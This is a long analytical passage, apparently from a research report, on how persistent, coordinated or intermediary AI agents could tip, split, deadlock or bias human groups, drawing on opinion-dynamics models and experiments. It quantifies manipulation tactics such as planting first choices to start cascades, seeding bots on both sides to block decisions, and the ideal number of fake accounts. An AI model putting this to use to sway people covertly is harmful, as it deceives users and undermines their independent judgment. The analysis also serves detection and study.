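Some models produce far lower thresholds. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) simulated a naming game in which people talk in groups as well as pairs, and each possible agreement takes hold only with probability β. They ran it on records of who met whom in a French high school. At β = 0.336, a single committed student out of 327 (0.3%) converted everyone in about 95% of runs. At β = 1, when every possible agreement took hold, a single committed student failed to overturn the convention.

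People who are slower to agree are easier to convert, because when agreements on B often fail, people who have heard A keep both names, which gives A time to spread. This effect has a limit. At β = 0.28, even a 3% minority did not take over, and both names stayed in use.

Movement can also reduce the size of the minority needed. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated people who follow the majority among their neighbors, and let committed members swap places with the people next to them. Committed members had to make up roughly 25% of the population if they stayed put, but only about a tenth of that if they moved even a little. Moving members can end up around the same person, convert that person and move on, and each convert then helps to convert others. Given enough time, most of the simulated groups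 tipped.

This could matter for AI agents, since an account can join a new community with almost no effort. But the simulated people have no preferences and face no penalty for standing out. The simulation also gives a newcomer as much influence as an old neighbor, whereas someone who moves between real communities arrives as a stranger.

### When people have a stake in the outcome

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members and none with confederates. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one student after another began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Students whose choices didn't match paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other color,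 so the first to leave blue paid the most.

From these payoffs, Andreoni and colleagues calculate the share of the group that must have left blue before it pays the others to follow:

threshold = ½ − ½ × (gain from the preferred color ÷ maximum penalty)

A gain worth 40% of the maximum penalty puts the threshold at 30%, and a gain worth 14% puts it at 43%. When the threshold was 23%, five of six groups changed to green, and when it was 30%, all six did. At 43%, none of the six did, although every member would eventually have earned more if the group had changed. In another six groups, the students set the penalties themselves, so high that the threshold averaged 40%, and only one group changed.

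These percentages count everyone who has left blue, including ordinary members who could still go back, so they do not measure the size of a committed minority. The experiment is most useful here for showing that expectations affect whether a group changes. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups changed when a poll asked students to state their preferred color. Four of six changed when students were told which color people in other groups preferred, and three of six changed when those who led the change were rewarded. Faster feedback about what others were choosing led only one group to change, and it made people less willing to go first, probably because it showed them how many others were still choosing blue.

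Ye and Zino describe another experiment in which people responded to more than what the current majority chose. In groups of 12 that included two to four bots, people tended to repeat their last choice, but were also drawn to an option whose support had just grown. A minority's chances may therefore depend on both its size and whether it seems to be growing.

### From names to public opinion

The experiment with the 194 players does not show that whoever controls a quarter of the accounts on a platform can flip public opinion, because that conclusion depends on five premises, all of them uncertain.

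1. A quarter is the critical mass. It was roughly that for people playing one game. Under other conditions, the models and experiments above give anything from 0.3% to more than 40%, so a quarter of the accounts might be far more than an operator needs or far too few.

2. A quarter of the accounts supplies a quarter of what people hear. Random pairing made sure of this in the experiment. On a platform, an account's share depends on who follows it.

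3. People gain by giving the same answer as others. The players lost money whenever they failed to match. Someone who tells strangers online that a bridge is unsafe usually loses nothing if they disagree. Disagreeing with friends or colleagues can be costly, so this premise is more plausible in close communities.

4. People have no preference of their own. The players had no reason to care what a stranger's face was called, and had used the old name for only part of one game. People often have views on politics or medicine that go back years. If their opinions follow the averaging rule with anchors of 0.3, agents that receive a quarter of everyone's attention move the group only 37% of the way to their position.

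5. Changing what people say changes what they believe. A group can switch names without anyone changing a belief, and the experiment recorded only the names that people typed.

The result applies best to actual conventions, such as a hashtag, the usual word for a disputed event or the tone that a forum tolerates. Centola and colleagues suggest applying it to standards of civility on Facebook, and to reports that the Chinese government encourages people to shift the tone of discussions on Weibo without revealing who they are. A few AI agents could plausibly shift the tone of a small forum, where they might write a quarter of the posts.

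## How persistent agents split a group or keep it from agreeing

In the cases so far, the persistent agents all held one position and succeeded if the group adopted it. An operator who only wants to divide a group, or keep it from deciding, has an easier task. Two agents with opposite positions can keep people's opinions apart for as long as the agents stay. If people ignore views far from their own, agents that share one position can draw part of the group toward it without the rest. If a decision needs more than a simple majority, agents that never change their position can block it.

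### Agents with opposite positions

Suppose Ana and Ben stand in a chain between two persistent agents, one at 0 and one at 1. Ana hears the agent at 0 and Ben, while Ben hears Ana and the agent at 1, and both divide their attention equally. At rest, their opinions a and b satisfy

a = (0 + b)/2 and b = (a + 1)/2

which gives a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. If the two start in full agreement at 0.5, they move to 0.25 and 0.75 in the first round, to 0.375 and 0.625 in the second, and then close in on 1/3 and 2/3. They end up there from any other start too, even if both begin at 0.9.

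Opposed agents divide a group only if its members hear them in different proportions. If everyone gives weight w₀ to the agent at 0 and w₁ to the agent at 1, the whole group ends up agreeing on w₁/(w₀ + w₁), which lies between the two agents' positions. Suppose instead that one half of the group gives weight w to the agent at 0, the other half gives the same weight to the agent at 1, and everyone gives weight h to the other half and the rest to their own. The halves then end up w/(w + 2h) apart. With w = 0.05, the gap is 0.11 if h is 0.2, 0.33 if h is 0.05, and 0.71 if h is 0.01. So agents with little influence can open a wide gap between communities that rarely hear each other. Anchors narrow the gap. If everyone starts at 0.5 with an anchor of 0.3, the gap of 0.33 shrinks to 0.09.

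A single operator can run the agents on both sides. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2022) treats choosing whom to target as an optimization problem, and the goals it considers include both the average and the variance of opinions.

Under the averaging rule, these opinions settle. But people usually talk to one person at a time, and Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) show in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* that such random meetings can keep opinions changing forever. In their model, a person who meets someone moves a fraction θ of the way toward that person's opinion. Suppose someone meets two agents equally often, one with a fixed opinion of 0 and the other of 1, and moves halfway each time. Five meetings in a row with the agent at 1 move this person from 0.5 to 0.98, and runs like this with either agent keep occurring. In the long run, the person's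 opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any θ, the long-run variance is θ/(4(2 − θ)), so the opinion's typical distance from 0.5 is 0.29 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.11 at θ = 0.1.

In the chain, Ana's opinion averages 1/3 over time and Ben's 2/3, but neither opinion ever settles. Lasting disagreement and endless fluctuation can also occur separately. Acemoglu and colleagues find that in large, well-mixed networks with few links to the stubborn agents, most people have nearly the same long-run average opinion, yet their opinions may fluctuate almost independently. A single poll of such a group would show disagreement even though the group has no lasting factions.

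### When people copy instead of averaging

In the voter model, everyone holds opinion A or B, and a person who meets someone adopts that person's opinion outright (θ = 1). Without persistent agents, or zealots, a finite group always reaches consensus eventually. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003) studied an infinite population on a grid with one zealot, who may copy a neighbor but keeps returning to A. On a line or a flat grid, everyone eventually adopts A. In three or more dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance, because a person's opinion, traced back through the people it was copied from, may never lead to the zealot.

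*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies groups with zealots on both sides. Suppose nearly everyone in a group of N people has adopted A, and the group includes Z zealots for B. Anyone who copies a random member has a Z/N chance of copying one of those zealots, so about Z people switch to B in each round, whatever the group's size. In a larger group, the zealots' pull toward an even split is weaker, but so are the chance swings that could carry the group to consensus. These effects cancel, so the spread of outcomes depends only on the number of zealots. The table applies the paper's formula to a large group in which anyone can copy anyone.

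| Zealots on each side | Typical distance from an even split | Time with one side above 60% | Time with one side above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 points | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 15 points | 53% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 8 points | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 5 points | 4% | under 0.1% |

By this calculation, 50 zealot accounts on each side would keep both sides below 60% on a platform of a million people about 96% of the time. But if all the ordinary members start on one side, a group that size takes about 6,900 rounds to get halfway to an even split, which is 19 years if people copy someone once a day. A group of 1,000 takes about 7 rounds. Without zealots, a group of a million would also need roughly a million rounds to reach consensus, so on a very large platform a few zealots mostly preserve a disagreement that would have outlasted the debate anyway. They matter more in a forum or an association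 with a thousand members.

If the two sides have unequal numbers of zealots, the average vote matches the split among the zealots. With 30 zealots for A and 20 for B, A averages 60% of the vote in a group of any size. An opponent of A could add 10 zealots for B to bring the average back to 50%, but the group would then be even less likely to agree.

The distance between opposed agents also affects how divided a group stays. Mobilia and colleagues simulated two opposed zealots on a grid. When the zealots were side by side, their effects largely canceled, and the group spent most of its time near consensus on one opinion or the other. The group was divided much more of the time when the zealots were far apart. This suggests that two AI agents arguing with each other in one thread would divide a forum less than the same two agents in different threads.

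The paper also compares the model's fluctuations with US presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, excluding those in which candidates beyond the top two won a substantial share of the vote. In the rest, the winner's share ranged from 47.8% to 61.05%. The resemblance is weak evidence that zealots keep elections close, because parties that adjust their programs to win votes would have the same effect.

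### When people ignore distant views

So far, everyone has kept listening to the same sources however far apart their opinions were. In models of bounded confidence, people average only the opinions that lie within a distance ε of their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

Suppose Ana's opinion starts at 0.6, Ben's at 0.4 and Cleo's at 0.2, everyone can hear everyone, and one or more persistent agents stay at 0.9. The result depends on how far an opinion can be from a person's own before they ignore it, and on how many agents there are.

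| Listening distance (ε) | Agents at 0.9 | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Cleo ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | any number | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1 to 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 4 or more | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At ε = 0.25, even Ana is too far from the agents to hear them, and the three people converge at 0.4. At ε = 0.35, Ana hears the agents and Ben hears Ana. Three agents move Ana to 0.74 in the first round, just close enough for Ben, at 0.4, to keep listening to her, so Ana draws Ben upward and Ben draws Cleo. Adding a fourth agent moves Ana to 0.77, too far for Ben to listen to her, so the operator converts only Ana instead of all three people.

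Taking a milder position can also keep an agent from being ignored. At ε = 0.25, a single agent at 0.7 brings all three people to 0.7. An agent at 0.9 is then close enough to influence them, so an operator who failed to win them over directly could do it in two steps.

*Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) reports the same reversal in larger groups. The simulations combined 50 ordinary people, whose opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, with 1 to 50 "radicals" whose opinions stayed fixed at 0.9. For some listening distances, each increase in the number of radicals slightly reduced the number of converts. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a somewhat larger number suddenly converted everyone, and adding still more reduced the number of converts again. The equations are the same if one charismatic leader counts as much as several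 radicals, so the four agents in the example could be one AI assistant that people give four times the usual weight.

In a second version, Hegselmann also had each person adopt the average listening distance of everyone they listen to. Since the radicals' distance is zero, listening to them made people less open, so the whole group converted suddenly only if people started out much more open than in the first version. Each combination of settings was run only once, with evenly spaced starting opinions, so the exact thresholds may not hold when opinions cluster at the start. The mechanism behind the reversal is easier to trust because it requires only that someone in the middle moves too fast for the others to follow.

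In work published in 2002, Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues studied how a few extremists at both ends of a scale could draw in a moderate majority. Each person in their model has an opinion and a level of uncertainty, and conversation changes both. Extremists are almost certain of their views, so they influence moderates much more than moderates influence them. According to *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015), relatively few extremists can convert a large part of the population when moderates are very uncertain. *The role of network topology on extremism propagation* adds that this can happen even if both ends start with the same number of extremists. *Persuasion dynamics* describes a version with 100 people and just two opposed extremists, in which the outcome again depends largely on how tolerant everyone else is. So the openness that helps people settle their differences also makes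 it easier for the most certain people to influence them.

When two stubborn groups compete, an operator can't count on winning by making its group larger or more extreme. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, found many cases where a group did best when it was neither very large nor very small, and neither extreme nor central. Small changes in the model's parameters could shift all the ordinary people from one stubborn group's side to the other's, and in some conditions stubborn groups made the population more moderate. This sensitivity makes it hard to predict how a given number of agents would affect a real community. The effect also depends on whether people ignore distant views, weigh them or move away from them.

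### A vote that needs a supermajority

Stubbornness has a more direct effect when a group has to reach a decision. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), tested this with 2,520 people recruited online. Each game split 24 players into two parties of 12. For 240 seconds, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a poll of some of the others. To win, a party needed more than 60% of the final votes, or at least 15 of 24. Players earned 2 units if their own party won, 0.5 if the other party won and nothing if neither did, so they had reason both to hold out for their party and to give in before time ran out.

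In the baseline games, each player's poll showed three members of each party. In other games, the researchers changed who saw whom, which was enough to favor one party even though every player still appeared in the same number of polls. Suppose 24 players each see a poll of six players. The polls then have 144 places, 72 for each party. If yellow players fill four places in each of 18 polls, yellow has a majority in three quarters of the polls. Purple players fill the other two places in those polls and all six in the remaining polls, where much of their influence is wasted. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts so that one party wins more seats than its votes would suggest.

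A player's assortment score is positive if they see mostly their own party and negative if they see mostly the other. A player scores 0.67 if their own party holds four of the six places they see, and −0.67 if it holds two. The influence gap is the difference between the two parties' average assortment scores.

In some games, the researchers replaced players with zealot bots, which always announced a vote for their own party. The table shows the favored party's average vote share, or the yellow party's where neither was favored.

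| Condition | Average vote share | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Polls favor one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots for one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | 51% | 15% |
| Bots for both parties | 50% | 0% |

The arrangement of polls alone gave the favored party a clear advantage in both votes and games won. The bots had a smaller effect: they raised their party's vote share by a statistically significant amount, but the party did not win significantly more games than its opponent. The six bots also made up a quarter of all players and half of their party. Their party received 53% of the vote, or 12.7 votes on average. Six of those votes came from the bots and about 6.7 from the 18 humans, six of whom already belonged to the party, so the net gain was less than one vote.

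The bots had a much larger effect on whether the group reached a decision, with deadlocks rising from 45% of games to 82%. Part of the reason is that fewer voters could be persuaded. In a normal game, a party needs its own 12 votes and those of any three of its 12 opponents. When six of those opponents are bots, the three votes must come from the other six. Every game with bots on both sides ended in deadlock, almost exactly as a model fitted only to the baseline games had predicted. The bots caused the deadlocks by never changing their votes, since bots that sometimes act at random have helped human groups out of deadlock.

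Each party has an incentive to use such bots, but if both do, everybody earns nothing. An outside operator who wants only to prevent a decision can supply bots to both sides. The result applies most directly to groups that need broad agreement to act, such as a jury or a project that requires 60% of its members to approve a change. Where a simple majority decides, an almost even vote still produces a winner. The experiment measured votes in a four-minute game between strangers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

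### How to tell whether agents caused a split

Even without any bots, 85% of games ended in deadlock when both parties saw mostly their own side, about as many as with six bots on one side. Such patterns of exposure are common outside the laboratory. Stewart and colleagues found significant influence gaps in six of eight European legislative chambers and in online political discussions before US elections. Observers therefore can't tell from a group's division alone whether agents caused it.

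People's earlier opinions can help show whether a split comes from opposed agents or from people's own anchors. If opposed agents cause the split and people have no anchors, long-run opinions don't depend on where people started. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for gradual persuasion, and *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) reports the same result for the voter model. Ana's current opinion should then follow from the sources she hears, and her opinion before the agents arrived should be of little use in predicting it. If the disagreement comes from people's own anchors, her earlier opinion should predict her current one well.

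The comparison is harder in practice because people choose their sources. Someone who already leaned toward 0 is more likely to follow an agent at 0, and the two opinions will match even if the agent changed nothing. Observers get better evidence when exposure changes for reasons unrelated to people's opinions, such as when a platform reorders its feed or agents enter some forums but not similar ones. Even then, they learn that persistent sources divided the group but not whether those sources were AI agents or people.

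Removing the suspected accounts provides another test, but its result depends on how people listen.

| Cause of the split | Do starting opinions matter? | After the agents leave |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed agents, no anchors | No | People who still hear each other converge |
| Agents, with people who ignore distant views | Yes | The camps can remain |
| People's own anchors, no effect from agents | Yes | The split remains |

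In the chain, Ana and Ben both reach 0.5 within one round of the agents leaving, if each then weights their own opinion and the other's equally. In the bounded-confidence example with four agents, Ana stays at 0.9 and the others at 0.35 even after the agents leave, because she and the others no longer listen to each other. So a platform that deletes the agents' accounts and sees no change in opinions can't conclude that the agents had no effect.

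## How many coordinated accounts pass for independent opinion

In the models so far, people average or copy opinions without considering where those opinions came from. Many economists who study social learning assume that people do consider the source. In Bayesian models, people treat what others say as evidence about a fact and weigh it by how often such sources are right. Several sources that agree are strong evidence if each reached its opinion independently, but if they all repeat one source, they are no stronger evidence than that source alone. An operator who runs several AI accounts therefore gains most when readers take them for separate people.

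### Counting one source five times

Suppose Ana thinks a bridge is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A source that is right 60% of the time then tells her it is unsafe. This multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60. Each further independent source like this multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, so five give odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.88. If the five are copies of one source, the correct probability is still 0.60.

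Double counting can also reverse a decision. If Ana inspects the bridge herself and finds it safe, and her inspections are right 80% of the time, she puts the chance that it is unsafe at 0.2. One source that disagrees raises that chance to 0.27, so she still thinks the bridge is probably safe. If she instead hears from five copies of that source and takes them for independent sources, the chance rises to 0.65, and she decides the bridge is probably unsafe.

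A little suspicion protects Ana more than one might expect. The table shows the probability she should assign to the bridge being unsafe when every account says it is and she hasn't inspected it herself.

| Accounts that agree | Ana is sure they are independent | Ana sees a 10% chance that all are copies | Ana knows they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
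| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Five independent sources of this quality would all agree only about 9% of the time, whereas copies always agree, so each extra account that agrees makes it more likely that Ana is looking at copies. An operator trying to persuade a reader like her does best with about four accounts and gains almost nothing from using twenty. Accounts that sometimes disagree with each other would be harder to discount. Ana's suspicion also makes her underrate real agreement. If the five accounts really are independent, her confidence should be 0.88, but it reaches only 0.73.

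Listening to more people doesn't always reveal the truth. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) models messages that sometimes flip as they pass from person to person. If one message in ten flips at each step, a message matches the truth 66% of the time after five steps and 55% after ten. Someone who knows how often messages flip in each direction can still learn the truth from enough independent chains of people, although the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the chains. Someone who is even slightly unsure whether messages flip more often one way than the other can never become certain, however many chains they hear. If most messages say that avocados are good for cholesterol, the claim may be true, or people may tend to exaggerate the benefits. The result applies to deliberate distortion as well as honest mistakes,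 so accounts that slant what they pass on could create the same doubt.

### Planted first choices

People often see what others chose but not why. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 diners who choose one after another between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each diner also has a private hint. All the hints are equally reliable. Suppose 99 hints favor B, but the diner whose hint favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can tell that the first one's hint favored A. The two diners' hints cancel out, and A still has a 51% chance of being better, so the second diner also goes to A. The second diner would have chosen A with either hint, so the third diner learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of each later diner, so all 100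 end up at A.

This is an information cascade, in which each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores their own information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show that cascades also start when neither option has an advantage. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and many others decide in turn whether to install an app that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time.

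1. Ana follows her evidence, so everyone can tell from her choice what it was.
2. If Ana installs the app and Ben's evidence is also good, he installs it too. If his evidence is bad, it cancels hers, and he tosses a coin.
3. If both install it, Cleo knows that Ana's evidence was good and that Ben's probably was. Two installations are 0.48/0.28 ≈ 1.71 times as likely if the app is good as if it is bad. Bad evidence of her own divides the odds by only 1.5, so she installs it anyway, with 53% confidence that it is good.
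4. Cleo would have installed it whatever her evidence, so her choice tells the next person nothing, and everyone after her does the same.

If Ana and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out and Cleo decides as if she were first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, a cascade begins once one option is two choices ahead. With evidence this weak, the group settles on the wrong option 37% of the time, so even after a thousand installations, the chance that the app is good is only 63%. If 101 people voted on their own evidence without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

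Now suppose the app is bad, and an operator's accounts are the first to install it.

| Planted first choices | Chance that the group settles on the bad app |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 100% |

Two accounts are enough to start a cascade in a group of any size, as long as people take them for ordinary users. General suspicion does little to prevent this. Even if everyone knows that 40% of early users are fakes who always install the app, three installations in a row still start a cascade. The timing of the accounts matters much more than their number. In the 1992 model, people treat a choice that goes against a running cascade as a mistake, so an account that joins late to oppose it has no effect.

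Cascades also break easily, because they rest on little evidence. A person with ordinary private evidence can't break one, but someone whose evidence is right more than 63% of the time will act on it instead of following the crowd. A public report can be even less accurate and still break a cascade. If a reviewer who is right 54% of the time calls the app bad, the next person will go back to using their own evidence, even after a million installations. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much occasional public news helps when private evidence is right 75% of the time. Without news, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one news item per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

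A cascade is this fragile only if people realize that followers add no evidence. If they count every choice as a separate judgment, 20 installations seem to give odds of more than 3,000 to 1, which no single review can outweigh. So an operator who has started a cascade with two accounts may still benefit from using the other eighteen.

### Why a larger crowd does not dilute copies

Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd is that every member's share of influence shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. This is enough only if members' errors are independent. If 200 of 1,000 equally influential accounts run on one model and start with the same error, they have the same effect as one member with a fifth of the influence.

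Suppose individual guesses are typically off by 10 points. If the errors of all 1,000 members are independent, the group's final opinion is typically off by 0.3 points. If 200 of the members are copies that share the same error, the final opinion is typically off by about 2 points, which makes the group about as accurate as 25 independent people. If the group grows to a million and a fifth of it are still copies, the error stays at 2 points. This happens even if the copies update their opinions like everybody else and nobody intends to mislead. For Golub and Jackson's condition to hold, the copies' combined share of influence has to shrink as the group grows, which is hard to check when nobody knows which accounts belong together.

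An operator of coordinated accounts may also choose which false belief to spread. In *When Is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (2022), Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius study a firm or government that interferes with people's learning so that they act in its interest rather than their own. It can exploit the same reliance on each other's information that makes crowds wise, because people also pass on what it has planted. Whether it succeeds depends on how people learn and how their network is structured, and some networks can't be manipulated.

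### One AI label that everyone sees

A single AI system can create false agreement without any fake accounts. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when a platform attaches an AI prediction, such as "likely false", to a news story. Users judge the story one after another. Each has a private impression and sees the label and the earlier judgments.

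If the AI is at least as accurate as one user's impression, the first user follows its label regardless of their own impression, and so does everyone after them. A thousand matching judgments then contain only one piece of evidence, the AI's prediction. An observer who counts them as independent opinions becomes more confident with every judgment added.

If users consider the AI less accurate than themselves, their early impressions still enter the record and can correct a wrong label. When impressions are right 70% of the time, such a crowd ends up right 89% of the time if the label is right and 62% if it is wrong. A crowd that simply follows the label is right only when the label is. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the crowd that follows the label is therefore right 75% of the time, while the crowd that treats it as weak evidence is right 82% of the time. Following the label is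 better only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI's labels were right 75% of the time, and people on their own were right barely more than half the time, so rational participants would always have followed the label. On average, participants gave the label only about half the weight of their own impression. That was still as much weight as they gave three or four earlier participants' judgments, or about six if they saw the label before forming an impression. About 20% of participants gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression. These estimates come from a single experiment, but they suggest that some people add little independent evidence when a label is present.

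In simulations, showing different users independent AI predictions largely solved the problem. When the AI was right 85% of the time and some people trusted it too much, the crowd's accuracy rose from 85% to 99%. But this requires AI systems with independent errors, and the nine language models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested tended to lean the same way.

### Going along without being convinced

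People also follow others to win approval or avoid conflict, which psychologists call normative influence, as opposed to the informational influence described so far. Knowing that accounts are coordinated affects the two differently. If Ana learns that one operator runs five accounts, she should count them as one source of evidence. But if she worries about being attacked online, facing five accounts can still be more unpleasant than facing one.

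In the 1970s, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how normative influence can build on itself, a process she called the spiral of silence. People who think their view is losing support become less willing to express it. Others then hear it less often, conclude that it has even less support, and fall silent too. The majority that people infer from what they see drives this process, and it may differ from the real one.

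Suppose 51 members of a forum support a new bike lane, 49 oppose it, and all of them say so. Four bots join the opponents, and the apparent count becomes 51 to 53. If ten supporters then go quiet, it becomes 41 to 53, and the remaining supporters have more reason to keep quiet. Opponents soon seem to have a clear majority, although nobody has changed their mind and most members still support the lane.

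Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated this process in *Are Social Bots a Real Threat?*. In their model, people hold one of two fixed opinions and decide only whether to express it, depending on what their neighbors say and how readily they censor themselves, while bots always express theirs. In a highly polarized population, bots that made up 2% to 4% of the network were enough to shift the climate of opinion to their side in about two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely people were connected.

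When two sides are evenly matched, each would win about half the time without bots, so the bots raise their side's chances only from roughly 50% to 67%. A side that starts well behind would presumably need more of them. The most central member of the network also determined the outcome 60% to 70% of the time, so one well-placed person could matter about as much as all the bots. Private opinions are fixed in the model, so the simulation can show only that bots change what people say.

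### Three AI agents against one person

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested how people respond when several AI agents agree. Each of 127 participants from the UK and the US discussed two statements in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. One statement was factual, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and the other concerned values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants knew that the agents were AI. They rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each of four rounds of messages.

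In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two agreed. In the gradual condition, one opposed from the start, a second began opposing in the third round, and the last did so in the fourth. The table shows average changes from the starting point over the four rounds, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

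| Average change, in points | Majority | Minority | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: opinion, in either direction | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Factual: opinion, away from the starting view | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Factual: confidence | +16 | +10 | +20 |
| Values: opinion, in either direction | 11 | 11 | 11 |

On factual statements, three opposing agents made people change their opinions more, but not reliably in the agents' direction. Some moved toward the agents, others became more certain of their original view, and most went back and forth. Net movement away from the starting view was about as large with a single dissenter, and the differences between conditions were not statistically reliable. At least one switch of sides occurred among 46% of participants in the majority condition, 37% in the gradual one and 26% in the minority one, but these differences could also be due to chance. On questions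 of value, the number of opposing agents made almost no difference.

People in the gradual condition ended up more confident about factual statements than people who faced a single dissenter. The researchers had scheduled the switches in advance, but some participants took each one as a sign that new reasons had emerged, as Ana would if she thought the agents were independent.

Lee and Lee also tried to separate compliance, in which social pressure leads people to give an answer they don't believe, from conversion, in which their belief changes. Participants rated both after each discussion. Neither rating differed reliably between the three conditions, although both were higher for factual statements and among people who were more accepting of AI. The psychologist Serge Moscovici's theory predicts that a majority produces compliance and a lone dissenter produces conversion, but the experiment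 doesn't show this. The self-ratings may miss influence that people didn't notice or didn't want to admit.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the number of agents. Three opposing agents supply more arguments than one, and the experiment had no condition in which a single agent made all the arguments. Participants' comments suggest that both the number of agents and their arguments mattered. One person followed the group because most agreed, while another changed their mind about a factual statement because an agent gave exact years and definitions.

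Many participants also considered whether the agents were independent. Some thought perfect agreement looked scripted, and participants rated the agents less trustworthy in the majority condition than in the minority condition. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that some people dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously. But these participants knew they were talking to machines. People who believe three accounts belong to three strangers have less reason to ask whether the accounts share a source.

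## AI systems that rewrite or summarize what people tell each other

An AI intermediary influences people through others they already know, so it doesn't need to attract followers or pass as independent, as fake accounts do. Suppose Ben mildly opposes closing the main street to cars and writes a post expressing an opinion of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). An AI polishes the post, which now reads as 0.44. Ana sees Ben's name on it and gives it the weight she always gives his opinions. If the same AI edits everyone's posts, its lean reaches Ana through all her friends.

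### Why an edit works like a persistent agent

Tsirtsis and colleagues model the AI as a rule that turns an opinion x into

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the weight that the original opinion keeps. An AI with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8 turns 0.4 into 0.44 and 1 into 0.98. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where people keep a weight λ on their initial opinion, each person then updates like this:

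xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·[m·(weighted average of the opinions of i's sources) + (1 − m)·ν]

The same equation describes a group in which everyone gives an influence weight of 1 − m, or 0.1 when m = 0.9, to a persistent agent whose opinion stays at ν. In a group of 1,000 people who all hear each other equally, an operator would need to add about 111 accounts to get the same weight. Ana could mute those accounts, but the AI's influence reaches her through her friends' messages, so she would have to mute her friends to avoid it.

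### How a small bias grows

The AI's one-off bias is the average change it makes to people's initial opinions before anyone has influenced anyone else. If the initial opinions average x̄₀, the one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀). For the AI above and an initial average of 0.4, the bias is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04.

Suppose everyone has the same λ and receives as much attention in total as they give, as when friends give each other equal weight. Without the AI, the group's average then stays where it started. With the AI, the average settles at a value x̄ that satisfies

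x̄ = λ·x̄₀ + (1 − λ)·[m·x̄ + (1 − m)·ν]

Solving for the shift gives

x̄ − x̄₀ = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias

The fraction is the amplification factor. At λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, it is 0.7/0.37 ≈ 1.89, so the bias of 0.04 becomes a shift of about 0.076. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.428 in the first round, 0.446 in the second and 0.457 in the third, and approaches 0.476. It keeps rising because the AI edits posts that already reflect its earlier edits.

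| Anchoring (λ) | m = 0.99 | m = 0.9 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.0 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

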